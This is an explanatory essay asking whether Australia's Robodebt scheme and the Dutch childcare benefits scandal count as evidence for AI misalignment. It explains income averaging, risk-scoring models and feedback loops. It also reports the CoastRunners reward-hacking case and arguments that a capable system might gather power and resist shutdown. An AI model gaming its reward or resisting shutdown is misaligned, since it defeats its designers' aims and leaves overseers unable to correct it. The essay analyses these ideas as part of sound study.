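# Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the case for AI misalignment

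## Two scandals and two ways of worrying about AI

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal are among the best-documented cases of governments harming people with the help of automated systems. In both countries, officials demanded money from people who did not owe it, many of them poor. Researchers and campaigners who worry about the harm AI does today often cite both cases. Other writers argue that far more advanced AI could one day kill very large numbers of people or take control from humans. They also need examples of automated systems that went wrong, but they seldom mention either scandal. They may have overlooked useful evidence, or they may have good reason to think the scandals have little to do with the danger they describe.

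Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019. The Australian government compared the earnings welfare recipients had reported with an estimate made by spreading their yearly income evenly over the fortnights, as if everyone earned a steady wage. According to Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement) [2026] FCA 1029*, the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest compensation, the government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that the scheme has since cost the government over A$2.4 billion.

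In the Netherlands, between about 2005 and 2019, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, or made them repay whole years of benefit over small mistakes. For part of that time it used a learned model to score how likely each application was to be wrong. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The number of people harmed is still disputed. About 69,000 applied for redress, and the state recognized more than 43,000 of them as victims, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026), a Dutch government notice. Four months after that notice, the newspaper NRC, citing seven people close to the assessments, reported that the finance ministry had recognized at least 20,000 parents in error, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven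 niets terug te betalen* (2026). If those sources are right, the true number is closer to 23,000.

### AI ethics critics and catastrophic-risk writers

AI ethics critics cite these cases most. They are researchers and campaigners concerned mainly with the harms that deployed systems do now and with who holds power over those systems. They fear more of what has already happened, on a larger scale and with less chance of redress. For them, a typical failure is a hiring program that marks down women's applications, or a face-recognition system that makes most of its errors on people with darker skin. The company or public body keeps using the system because the people it hurts cannot make them stop. Whether the software is crude or sophisticated, these critics tend to ask who bought it, whom it is used to judge, and whether those people can find out why they were judged as they were.

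Robodebt fits this picture closely. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2) [2021] FCA 634* (2021), a summary of the judgment on an earlier settlement, Justice Bernard Murphy pointed to the "profound asymmetry in resources, capacity and information" between welfare recipients and the government. He noted that many recipients were poorly placed to understand the basis of a debt, let alone challenge it. Commentators often drew lessons about technology as well as administration. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*, an article in the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, presented the findings of the public inquiry into Robodebt as a warning about how government uses automated and AI systems.

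Catastrophic-risk writers argue that advanced AI could kill or disempower people on a very large scale. The philosopher Leonard Dung gives a compact version of their case in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks* (2023), which lists Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and Stuart Russell among those who have raised the concern. They are concerned about a later system that outdoes people at planning, persuasion, hacking and science, and that could overpower humanity if its goals called for that. Their argument does not require that the chatbots of 2023 could have done this.

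The usual argument for why its goals would call for that, which Dung takes from Bostrom, has two premises. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that intelligence, understood as skill at reaching goals, places almost no limit on what those goals are, so a very capable system need not have decent ones. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that a system will usually do better at reaching its goals, whatever they are, if it stays in operation and gathers resources and power. Together, they suggest that a very capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to resist anyone who tried to switch it off. Dung reports the two theses without defending them, and philosophers dispute the first in particular.

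On this view, the danger differs from accidents such as plane crashes, which usually have a limited reach in time and space, and from misuse such as bombing, which requires a person who keeps choosing to do harm. A powerful system with a harmful goal could keep working against people even after everyone involved wanted it to stop. Dung argues that this possibility deserves attention even if it is unlikely, and compares it to insuring a house against fire. He cites a 2022 survey of AI researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction.

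AI ethics critics worry about powerful institutions using poor or biased tools, while catastrophic-risk writers worry about highly effective systems aimed at the wrong goal. The two concerns are compatible, and some people hold both. But many AI ethics critics believe that talk of future systems draws attention and money away from people whom current systems are hurting. Catastrophic-risk writers answer that the number of lives at stake justifies the attention.

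### Misalignment and the boat race

The catastrophic-risk argument depends on misalignment. A system is misaligned when it pursues or serves something other than what it was meant to. Dung defines misalignment somewhat more narrowly, as a mismatch between an AI system's goals and the goals its designers intended for it.

The standard illustration comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe training a program to play it by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries out actions and gradually comes to favour those that earn it more reward. A human player understands that the aim is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. Clark and Amodei used the score as the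 reward because they assumed that a program that scored well would also race well.

The program found a lagoon away from the course where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, and it never needed to finish the course. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

The training was a case of optimization, which means selecting the option that scores highest on some measure. The code and the training worked, but the measure failed. The score was a target proxy, a measurable stand-in for the designers' actual goal, and it matched that goal only as long as nobody found a way to raise one without the other. OpenAI presented the episode as harmless in itself but as an example of a wider problem: it is often infeasible to specify exactly what a program should do, so engineers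 fall back on "imperfect but easily measured proxies". The boat has been a stock example ever since. DeepMind (2020) used it to explain how partial rewards, which engineers give along the way to make a task easier to learn, can change which behaviour is best.

The example is popular partly because it rules out incompetence, the most obvious alternative explanation. Losing to mediocre players does not make a chess program misaligned, since it may be trying to win and be bad at chess. Dung argues that the boat's program did not lack ability, because racing in the ordinary way is easier than working out the exact loop that maximizes the score. A weaker program might never have found the loop and might have raced as intended. If a system behaves worse because it is more capable, incompetence cannot be the cause. This also interests people who worry about catastrophe, because it suggests that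 more capable systems could fail to do what they were built for in more damaging ways.

Dung defines "goal" broadly, which matters when his account is applied to a government scheme rather than a game. In his sense, a system has a goal if ascribing one to it helps people predict, understand or control what it does. The system needs no inner life or understanding. Typically, it heads for the same state from many starting points and returns to it when pushed off course. The boat program easily meets this definition, but it is much less clear that a procedure for dividing yearly income by 26 does.

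Dung also measures alignment against what the designers want. A system that carries out a malicious order is aligned in this technical sense, and Dung treats whose values a system ought to follow as a separate ethical question. In a footnote, he considers a social media recommendation system that is meant to show people what they would enjoy but is trained on clicks or viewing time because those are easy to count. It might show users ever more extreme material. This would resemble the boat race, except that people would be harmed. But Dung concedes that if the company wanted viewing time all along, it is doubtful that the system was misaligned. Comparing Robodebt with the boat race raises the same doubt about what the Australian government wanted.

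People who catalogue AI failures have tended to keep the two sorts apart. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, files the boat race under "AI system safety, failures, and limitations" and discrimination under a separate heading. It lists the AI as the main cause of the boat race incident and the outcome as unintentional. Although a filing scheme has to put each case somewhere, one event can involve both a bad measure and an unjust institution.

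### Warning shots, and three possible answers

Writers on catastrophic AI risk have a particular difficulty with evidence, because the event they fear has never happened and in its worst form would leave nobody to learn from it. This gives them a strong interest in warning shots, which are unintended AI failures that stop short of catastrophe and show people the larger danger in time to act on it. Even a terrible failure is not a warning shot if it is unrelated to that danger, or if people don't see the connection while they can still do something about it.

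The boat race has persuaded few people outside the field, perhaps because it did no damage. The two scandals did a great deal of damage before they ended. In Australia the authorities cancelled debts and refunded money, and in the Netherlands the government fell. If these were cases of misalignment, catastrophic-risk writers have had two large, real and carefully investigated examples for years, with victims the public already knows about. There are at least three possible answers to whether they were.

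One answer is that the scandals are evidence of misalignment. Each government said it had a legitimate aim, to recover money people owed or to pay benefits only to those entitled to them, but each ran a system that produced something else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that the scheme's use of income averaging did not give accurate results or comply with social security law. If the number or value of debts raised replaced the original purpose, it clearly resembles the boat's score, and writers on catastrophic risk have been neglecting some of their best material. Someone who gives this answer has to show that the schemes were pushing some measure upwards and were not merely inaccurate, like the chess program that loses.

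Another possibility is that the scandals were a different kind of failure, in which people did wrong and computers made it faster. Beach recounts that Robodebt continued despite numerous tribunal decisions against income averaging and legal advice that it was not a lawful basis for a debt. Before the public inquiry brought new evidence to light, the Federal Court of Australia had been more inclined to see a massive "stuff-up" than a conspiracy. On either view, the failure lay with ministers and officials, and the program did what they had set it to do. Catastrophic-risk writers would then be right to leave the case to lawyers, political scientists and AI ethics critics. But people chose the measure behind every misaligned system, including the boat, so human responsibility cannot by itself show that a case is of a different kind.

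The remaining answer is that the scandals bear on some parts of the catastrophic-risk argument and not on others. That argument is a chain of separate claims. Some are about designers and institutions, and say that they will settle for measures that are easy to count and will miss the resulting errors or be slow to correct them. Others are about the machines, above all the claim that a capable system will acquire power and resist being switched off. A welfare scheme could be good evidence for the claims about institutions without being evidence for the claims about machines. It could even count against one of the argument's claims. Dung suggests that misaligned systems tend to be less useful, which gives people less incentive to deploy them. A government that kept a faulty system running for more than four years seems to fit poorly with that suggestion, unless the system was useful to it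 in some other way.

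## How Robodebt turned yearly incomes into debts

Under Australia's Social Security Act 1991, the income support people can receive for a fortnight depends on what they earned in that fortnight, so that they get help when their work dries up. Tax records are less detailed. Employers report how much they paid a worker and over what period, and they may give that period as the whole financial year. Such a record can have the right total without showing whether the worker earned anything in a particular fortnight. The officials who designed Robodebt filled in the missing detail by treating the pay as if it had been earned evenly over the reported period.

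The Royal Commission described the procedure in the overview of its final report, most of which appears in the blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). According to Services Australia, which now handles welfare payments, the scheme had several versions under different names between early 2015 and late 2019. The best documented version is the Online Compliance Intervention, which the Department of Human Services launched in July 2016 and fully rolled out that September.

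### From a tax record to a debt

The department, which paid benefits under the name Centrelink, used computers to compare the pay that employers had reported to the tax office with the total earnings each person had declared to Centrelink. For the financial years from 2010–11 to 2012–13, the comparison produced 866,857 possible overpayments. A mismatch was weak evidence of an overpayment, because someone who claimed benefits for three months of the year and worked for the other nine could have one even if they had reported their earnings correctly.

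The department then sent a letter to the person's account on a government website or to the last address it held. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) describes this stage in detail. Richard Glenn wrote it as acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints about federal agencies. The letter gave people 21 days to go online and "confirm" the income it listed, and the department sent a reminder if they had not done so after 14. Until 20 January 2017 the letter gave no telephone number for the team handling these cases. According to the Royal Commission's overview, staff had deliberately left the number out to make people respond online. Many of the people targeted had stopped claiming benefits years earlier and had since moved house, and some first heard of the matter from a debt collector.

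The letter also shifted the burden of proof. The department could legally demand pay records from employers, but it stopped doing so under the new scheme. People who disputed the figure had to supply their earnings for each fortnight, for periods up to five years earlier. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months, and some of their employers had since closed or would not help.

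Glenn accepted that the calculation would be accurate for people who could reconstruct their earnings and enter them properly. For everyone else, the software filled the gaps by income averaging. It divided the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given, which was often the full year. It did this when people failed to respond, left fortnights blank, or agreed that the yearly figure was right.

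Glenn's office received a complaint from a man he calls Mr S, a casual security guard whose pay changed with his shifts. Mr S said he had claimed benefits only when he was not working. He confirmed the tax office's figure online because it was the correct total for the year. The department averaged it and told him he owed A$3,777.43. It reduced the debt to zero after he asked for a reassessment and gave more detail about his earnings.

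The department recorded an overpayment for every fortnight in which a person's averaged income was more than they could earn while receiving the full benefit. It often added a ten per cent "recovery fee", which the software applied automatically to anyone who had not responded. It then took instalments from the benefits of people who were still claiming and required everyone else to arrange repayment. If they did not, it could send debt collectors after them or take their tax refunds. The notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debts.

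### A worked example

Suppose a woman works for 13 fortnights of the year and earns A$2,000 in each, for a total of A$26,000. In the other 13 fortnights she has no work, claims unemployment benefit and truthfully declares that she earned nothing, so she owes the government nothing. But her employer reports the A$26,000 as pay for the whole financial year.

Averaging gives her A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. Suppose too that the income test ignores the first A$104 of earnings in a fortnight, cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar from there to A$254, and cuts it by 60 cents for each dollar above that. For each fortnight on benefit, the calculation then runs:

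- first A$104: no reduction
- next A$150 at 50 cents in the dollar: A$75.00
- remaining A$746 at 60 cents in the dollar: A$447.60

The total is A$522.60 a fortnight, or A$6,793.80 over the 13 fortnights, provided her benefit was at least that large. The ten per cent fee would bring the demand to A$7,473.18. These rates are illustrative, since Robodebt covered several years of claims. Other rates would change the false debt, but the true debt would still be zero.

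This debt appeared even though the woman declared her income correctly, the employer reported the right total, and the division was correct. If she had worked her 13 fortnights consecutively and the employer had given those dates, averaging would have assigned A$2,000 to each of them and nothing to the rest, so no debt would have appeared. The result depended on dates that employers had no duty to report precisely.

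Something similar happened to Ms H, another of Glenn's complainants. She said she had left a job in November 2010 and had told Centrelink this when she claimed benefits. The tax data listed the job as lasting the whole financial year, and the software spread her pay across the full year. The department demanded A$5,874.53 from her, but the debt eventually fell to zero. Glenn took his cases from complaints, so they are good evidence of how the error arose but not of how common it was.

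Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose pay is steady. But in September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's senior legal advisers, said that averaged tax data could support a debt only if further evidence showed that the person had earned a consistent fortnightly income over exactly the period the employer had declared.

### Why the error leaned against recipients

If an average is too high for some fortnights, it must be too low for others. These errors do not cancel out in the example because only the fortnights on benefit can produce a debt, and people tend to claim benefits when they are earning least. If a person's average income is *a* over the whole period and *c* in the fortnights when they claimed, averaging overstates their income while on benefit by *a* − *c* per fortnight. For the woman in the example, this is A$1,000, because she earned nothing while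 claiming. Averaging understates her income only in the fortnights when she was working and not claiming.

For someone who claims all year, *a* and *c* are the same, and averaging can even help. At the rates above, a man on benefit who earns nothing one fortnight and A$400 the next should lose A$162.60 of benefit over the two fortnights. Averaging treats him as earning A$200 in each, so he loses only A$96, because the untaxed A$104 now applies to his earnings in both fortnights. Glenn found that averaging had favoured some people with uneven earnings and overstated the debts of others. He asked the department whether it had modelled how many debts were likely to be too high and how many too low, and it said it had not.

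Among people who had reported their income correctly, the data-matching tended to pick out those whom averaging would harm. Someone who claimed all year and declared every dollar would show no difference between the two yearly totals, so there was little reason to send them a letter. But an equally honest person who claimed for only part of the year could show a large difference.

### Averaging by hand

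Officials averaged incomes long before Robodebt. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report on the conduct of six people involved in the scheme, traces the practice back more than 30 years. Officials used it when tax records suggested that someone had declared too little income and a full investigation had failed to establish when the person earned the money.

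In the years before Robodebt, data-matching found roughly 300,000 mismatches a year. Staff ranked them by risk and investigated about 20,000. According to Glenn, compliance officers contacted the person if necessary and could require payslips by legal notice. If that was not enough, they used the department's powers to obtain fortnightly payroll records from the employer. The department's guidelines allowed averaging only "if every possible means of obtaining the actual income information has been attempted". The legal magazine LSJ quotes the Royal Commission as finding that officers had used averaging "relatively seldom", usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other information that suggested the result was reliable.

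The National Anti-Corruption Commission adds that the older practice, in which an officer at least looked for the real figures first, apparently produced few overestimates and few, if any, complaints. The lack of complaints is weak evidence, since people who did not know how officials had reached a figure might not have known they had grounds to object.

This history let the scheme's defenders say that nothing had changed. The New Daily's *Robodebt inquiry probes department role* (2022) reports that a departmental official, Ms Harfield, admitted at a Royal Commission hearing that it had been incorrect to tell a superior that the method was the same and that averaging was only a last resort. She said others had described it to her that way. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017) more usefully distinguished the calculation,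 which was the same, from the information going into it, which had changed. Robodebt used averaging in place of the investigation that officers had formerly carried out before they averaged.

That change came a year before the software. From July 2015 the department ran what Glenn calls an interim process, in which staff worked through 100,000 mismatches by hand under the new rules. They no longer asked employers for records. If someone gave no reply or an incomplete one, an officer averaged the tax data and calculated the debt. The Online Compliance Intervention later did the same automatically. So averaging without evidence did not depend on a computer, and replacing the software alone would not have stopped it.

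The interim process was still less dangerous than its successor. Everyone who responded spoke to a compliance officer, who could listen to an explanation and enter the right figures. The 100,000 cases were also generally the ones more likely to involve a real debt.

### What the software changed

In September 2016 the department went from a limited release of about 1,000 cases to sending 20,000 letters a week, about as many as the files its officers had previously reviewed in a year. It planned roughly 783,000 interventions for 2016–17, about 39 times the old annual number. The letters notified people of a mismatch, although some later accounts, including the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*, describe them as debt notices. Glenn reports that 126,571 people received debt notices under the new system in 2016.

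In the department's own 2015 pilot, only 40 per cent of people contacted the department after the first letter, and half of those went ahead with the tax office's figure. The department therefore had good reason to expect that, if the same pattern held on a larger scale, about 80 per cent of cases would end without anyone supplying fortnightly earnings. Officials had once treated averaging as a last resort, but by 27 January 2017 it had been used to calculate the debts of 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those subject to the online system, according to departmental figures cited in the Royal Commission's overview.

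In about 20 per cent of cases in this period, people explained the mismatch and turned out to have no debt. Critics called this an error rate. Glenn objected that it was reasonable to ask people about a mismatch, and he noted that the manual process had produced a similar share. But the figure did not measure how many of the remaining debts were false. It left out people who owed nothing but never saw the letter and received an averaged debt. Glenn also lacked the full facts, since the National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official had intentionally misled his office.

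The software also had ordinary faults. It sometimes deleted earnings that people had already declared. When it failed to recognize two versions of an employer's name as the same business, it could count the same earnings twice. Nobody had tested the screens with the people who would have to use them. Even if programmers had fixed all of these faults, the woman in the example would still have had the same false debt, because the averaging worked as its designers intended.

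IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the Commission also called the system "extremely rigid" because its coded rules stayed in force until a person changed them.

During the interim process, officers applying the new rules by hand could also create false debts. But they could only get through so many files, and anyone who answered the letter reached a person who could understand that a casual worker had not worked for half the year. Automation removed both limits on the harm.

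The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies using automated decisions give people a clear way to seek review, explain the process in plain language, and make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also proposed a body with the power to audit the technical workings of such systems and their fairness to the people affected.

### The people and the money

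Counts of the people affected by Robodebt vary. Justice Murphy of the Federal Court gave a figure of about 433,000 in June 2021, in his judgment approving the first class action settlement. The Australian Greens give 453,000. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a government statement, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. The court's figure is the clearest because it counts people against whom the government asserted unlawful debts.

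The government's 2015 budget package was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through income matching. For the first three years of records alone, officials predicted gross savings of A$1.1 billion from the 866,857 reviews, or almost A$1,270 per review. According to the Royal Commission's overview, this prediction was flawed because officers had already examined the 20,000 or so most suspicious files for each of those years, and those had probably yielded most of the money that people really owed. The many remaining files were likely to contain fewer and smaller real debts, although averaging could still produce debts on paper.

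Automation also saved less than expected. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries.

After the government stopped averaging incomes, it refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. The write-off is almost as large as the court's total for all the unlawfully asserted debts, so it evidently includes debts that people had already paid, and adding the two sums would count those debts twice. According to the Australian Greens' page, the Royal Commission put the net cost to the government at A$565 million.

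The government settled a class action over Robodebt in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to begin, and the Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2021. It was worth A$1.872 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts. The government reached a further settlement in 2025, which the court approved in 2026. This helped bring the total cost to more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News.

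Some of the people Robodebt pursued had been overpaid. But the Royal Commission could not establish how many of their true debts, calculated from payslips, were less than the cost of collecting them.

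## What the algorithm did in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The algorithm in the Dutch scandal ranked applications by how likely they were to contain a mistake, and officials then examined those at the top of the list. It did not calculate debts, unlike Robodebt's software, whose calculations produced false ones. The algorithm has a much larger role in some accounts. According to a case summary from the University of Antwerp, software searched parents' paperwork for the slightest mistake, stopped their benefit automatically and reclaimed everything they had received.

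Dutch official documents describe several separate practices that this account treats as one. Officials read the law so strictly that a parent could lose the whole benefit over a small mistake. They barred many parents from repaying in instalments, investigated whole groups of parents at once, and kept a register of suspected fraud. They also used the scoring algorithm, the risk classification model, but the strict reading of the law could ruin parents whom the model had never selected.

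### How a small mistake became a large debt

The Dutch government pays part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. Amnesty International's report on the model, *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), puts the government's share at up to 96 per cent for low-income families and a third for those with high incomes. Toeslagen, then the tax authority's benefits division, paid the money in advance, often before anyone had checked the claim, and worked out the final amount later. Parents who had received too much had to return the difference.

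Paying first also made fraud easier. Around 2013 the Dutch public learned that a criminal group had brought people over from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), says that Toeslagen had been focusing more on fraud since 2011, partly because of political decisions, and that the "Bulgarian fraud" strengthened this tendency.

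Officials treated the right to childcare benefit as all or nothing. If parents left a signature off the childcare contract, or paid their own share late or only in part, the tax authority could demand back everything they had received. Officials held that the law did not let them scale the repayment to the mistake, and the highest administrative court repeatedly agreed. The average demand was €27,500 to €30,000, according to the University of Antwerp's summary.

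Suppose a couple's childcare costs €10,000 a year. The benefit covers 96 per cent, or €9,600, and they should pay the other €400, but they pay only €250. A proportionate rule might count only the €9,850 that the provider received and cover 96 per cent of it, or €9,456. The couple would then repay €144. Under the all-or-nothing reading, they would repay the full €9,600, or €28,800 over three such years.

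Few families could pay such a sum at once, but the tax authority refused instalments to anyone it had marked for "intent or gross negligence". Amnesty reports that parents whom officials had labelled as fraudsters received this further mark by default if they had been paid more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000 in total. Nobody checked whether they had meant to deceive. The tax authority used the €3,000 threshold to process thousands of requests for payment plans faster. A debt of €9,600 would put a family over that threshold, where one of €144 would not. The tax authority therefore treated the size of a debt as a sign of bad faith, even where the debt was large only because of how officials read the law.

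### Group investigations and the fraud register

In 2013 the tax authority set up a team called the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators, or CAF, to find people who organized benefit fraud. It often investigated childcare businesses and childminding agencies. An investigation might start after a tip from the police or the public health service about inconsistent timesheets, or after several parents' accounts were opened in quick succession from one internet address. Officials then gathered data on the parents connected with the business. In one case the tax authority stopped the benefits of 232 families. In 2017 the National Ombudsman called this approach disproportionately harsh.

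Officials looked up the nationalities of the parents in these groups and listed them in internal summaries. They thought a shared nationality might show that people came from the same circle and had organized a fraud together. Amnesty reports that a tip about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals led to an investigation of all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants.

The model did not choose these groups. The tax authority told the data protection authority that CAF sometimes checked the model's scores after receiving a tip, to see whether many of the applications involved had scored highly. The scores therefore played a supporting role in some group investigations.

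The fraud register, known as FSV, was a database. According to PwC, the accountancy firm that the tax authority hired to study the register's effects, it mainly held fraud warnings and requests for information, so that staff investigating someone could find earlier reports. Several divisions could add and change entries, each by its own standards. *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* (Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, 2025), which applies methods from safety engineering to the scandal, found that caseworkers could not tell who had entered a warning, altered it or acted on it.

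Enbergs and colleagues describe a related mistake at the national debt collection centre that didn't depend on an algorithm. Officials at another office ticked a box labelled "1x1" on some files to show that a person's case needed further assessment. Staff at the centre, who had been misinformed about the mark, took it as confirmation of fraud and refused those people personal payment plans.

### What the model predicted

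Toeslagen built the risk classification model in 2013 for childcare benefit and rent benefit, and used it from April 2013 to November 2019. Each month the model scored new applications and changes to existing ones that were waiting for approval. The score estimated the risk that an application was incorrect, whether by honest mistake or deliberately. Part of the model's stated purpose was to help officials catch mistakes early, so that parents would not go on receiving too much and then face a large bill.

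Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament from the junior finance minister, explains how staff developed the model. They gave it thousands of applications that officials had checked by hand and found to be correct or incorrect. They also chose indicators, or facts about each application, that they thought might separate the two. Training kept the indicators that helped predict mistakes and gave each a weight. If mistakes were more common among families living more than, say, ten kilometres from their childcare, the model would raise the score of every family beyond that distance.

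For childcare benefit, the indicators included the type of care, the parents' income and existing benefit debts, the number of children, and whether the applicant had a partner. A small personal contribution often added a lot to the score, because officials had found more mistakes in such applications. Low-income families make the smallest contributions, so this indicator also tended to single them out.

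The model gave each application a score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent scored below 0.2. Officials in principle checked everything above 0.8 and then worked downwards. According to the finance ministry's letter, the number they checked depended on how many staff were available. They checked about 26,000 childcare applications over the roughly 80 months the model was in use, or about 325 a month. The data protection authority reports that they received the 100 highest-scoring applications, apparently each month, but given the total, that cannot have been the usual number.

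### Nationality and other inputs

One indicator recorded whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff included it because of the Bulgarian fraud and because, in their experience, applicants without Dutch nationality had more trouble with the forms and made more mistakes. The model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities, and it treated someone with both Dutch and Turkish nationality as Dutch.

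A scorecard from May 2018 added 8 points for one value of the nationality field and subtracted 1 point for the other. Officials said that lacking Dutch nationality raised the risk, so the 8 points evidently went to applicants without it and to those whose nationality was missing from the data. Those points alone were not enough for a high score, but of two otherwise identical applicants, the one without Dutch nationality was more likely to have their application reviewed by an official.

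By law, some foreign applicants qualify for the benefit only if they are lawfully resident, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence, or for whether citizens of other European Union countries had registered with a Dutch municipality. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that using nationality was unnecessary, unlawful and discriminatory. In December 2021 it fined the finance minister, who was responsible for the tax authority, €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data, the magazine Computable reported.

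Removing the nationality field would not have made the model neutral. A government analysis in 2022 found that an indicator combining people's age with their citizen service number also had a discriminatory effect. People born in the Netherlands normally get this number as babies, while immigrants get it when they arrive, so the combination could act as a feature proxy, an input that correlates with a protected trait. Among the 1,000 highest scores for childcare benefit, single parents, people without Dutch nationality and families with incomes below €20,000 were overrepresented. The ministry attributed this partly to low-income families receiving the largest benefits, but it could not rule out bias.

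The data protection authority obtained eight scorecards, dated between March 2016 and April 2019, that listed the model's indicators and their points, so data specialists could have read how it scored people. The officials who checked an application could not see why the model had selected it, and neither could the people affected. Amnesty calls the model a "black box" that changed how it worked without instructions from programmers, but staff refreshed it with new examples from time to time and sometimes added or removed indicators.

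### What happened after a high score

An official compared the selected application with the legal requirements and, if something seemed wrong, asked the parent for documents. The officials did not know what score the application had received. New applicants received nothing while they waited. The wait lasted from one month to several months and could itself put them in financial difficulty. People who already received the benefit kept getting the old amount but had to wait for any increase they had requested.

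This account differs from Amnesty's, in which selection suspended a parent's benefits, and even more from the University of Antwerp's claim that benefits stopped without any human assessment. The ministry had reasons to play down the model's effects, but the data protection authority, which found against the ministry, also says that officials checked each selected application by hand.

Even with that check, according to the ministry, parents wrongly lost benefit when they did not send documents or when Toeslagen failed to record them properly. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by Toeslagen, now a separate agency, examined 600 childcare files that the model had selected. Officials had requested information in 448 of them and received no reply or an incomplete one in 221. They sent a reminder in only 71 of those 221 cases and reduced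 or stopped the benefit without one in the rest. The study drew its sample according to how cases had ended, so these proportions may not hold for all the files.

Across both benefits, officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of the applications the model selected. These cases include people who had lost a letter or whose documents Toeslagen had lost, so the figure does not show how often the officials were right or how good the model was at finding mistakes.

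### The feedback loop

Officials' decisions about parents were also used to train risk models. Drawing on an investigation by PwC, Enbergs and colleagues describe how this could turn suspicion into apparent evidence. The tax authority kept a monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence. Enbergs and colleagues treat this list as separate from the central register of fraud warnings, though other accounts tend to describe a single blacklist. If a new warning concerned someone on the list, one of several risk models flagged it and sent it to a caseworker. Until 2019, the tax authority also used data from the list to train and test those models.

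If officials put a woman on the list because of an unproven suspicion, a caseworker checks her more often than other people and is more likely to find a mistake, or to think there is one. Her data also train the models to rate people like her as risky, so they flag more of them. Each round seems to confirm the last, even if she and the others make no more mistakes than anyone else. People stayed on the list for an average of 4.8 years, long enough for this cycle to repeat several times.

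Enbergs and colleagues do not name the models, so the risk classification model may not have been one of them. They also do not estimate how many people the loop harmed. The risk classification model did have its own loop, because staff retrained it partly on applications it had selected. If officials had wrongly marked one of these applications as incorrect because a document was missing, the model would presumably have learned from the wrong label.

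But staff also gave the model some applications chosen at random, which is a common way to weaken such a loop because it includes cases the model would have passed over. The weight of the nationality indicator fell as the model received more correct applications from people without Dutch nationality. The ministry suggested that better guidance, some of it in other languages, had helped these applicants make fewer mistakes. Staff removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018, after more than five years of use, and from the rent model after April 2019.

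### How many victims the model accounts for

No source establishes how many people became victims because of the model. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* has the best available figures. The model selected almost 93,000 applications, about 67,000 for rent benefit and 26,000 for childcare benefit. They came from just over 80,000 people, about 5,500 of whom the state had recognized as victims of the childcare benefits scandal by early 2024.

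The 5,500 are about one in eight of the more than 43,000 people recognized as victims by 2026, though the two counts date from different years. This overlap does not show that the model caused their problems. It may have flagged some of them only for their rent benefit, and others may have got into trouble through a group investigation or a routine check in another year. The model may also have contributed to cases outside the 5,500, because officials shared its scores more widely. PwC concluded in 2023 that use of the model and its scores in joint work with other bodies had not directly led to benefits being cut or stopped. Amnesty, whose report is about the model, calls it a "small but important and underreported aspect" of the scandal.

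### The same law without the model

The scandal's earliest cases date from about 2005, eight years before the model, so some of the harm would certainly have occurred even if Toeslagen had never built it. Group investigations would probably have continued too, because they started from tips.

Toeslagen also chose applications to check in other ways. One method, called "high benefit, high risk", picked people who received large amounts. The agency's 2024 study compared childcare files selected by this method with files selected by the model and found no sign that officials had treated the model's cases more harshly. Officials had gone back to the same case for the same year in 53 of the model's 600 childcare files and in 67 of the 600 others. Among people who had not fully replied, officials had sent reminders to about a third of those selected by the model but to only 7 per cent of the others.

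This evidence has limits. The agency was examining its own conduct, although two outside professors oversaw the work. The researchers recorded what officials did in each case but did not judge whether the decisions were right. Their comparison for rent benefit failed because the other group was unsuitable. But the childcare results fit the ministry's statement that the number of checks depended on the number of staff. Without the model, those staff would therefore probably have checked other applications under the same law.

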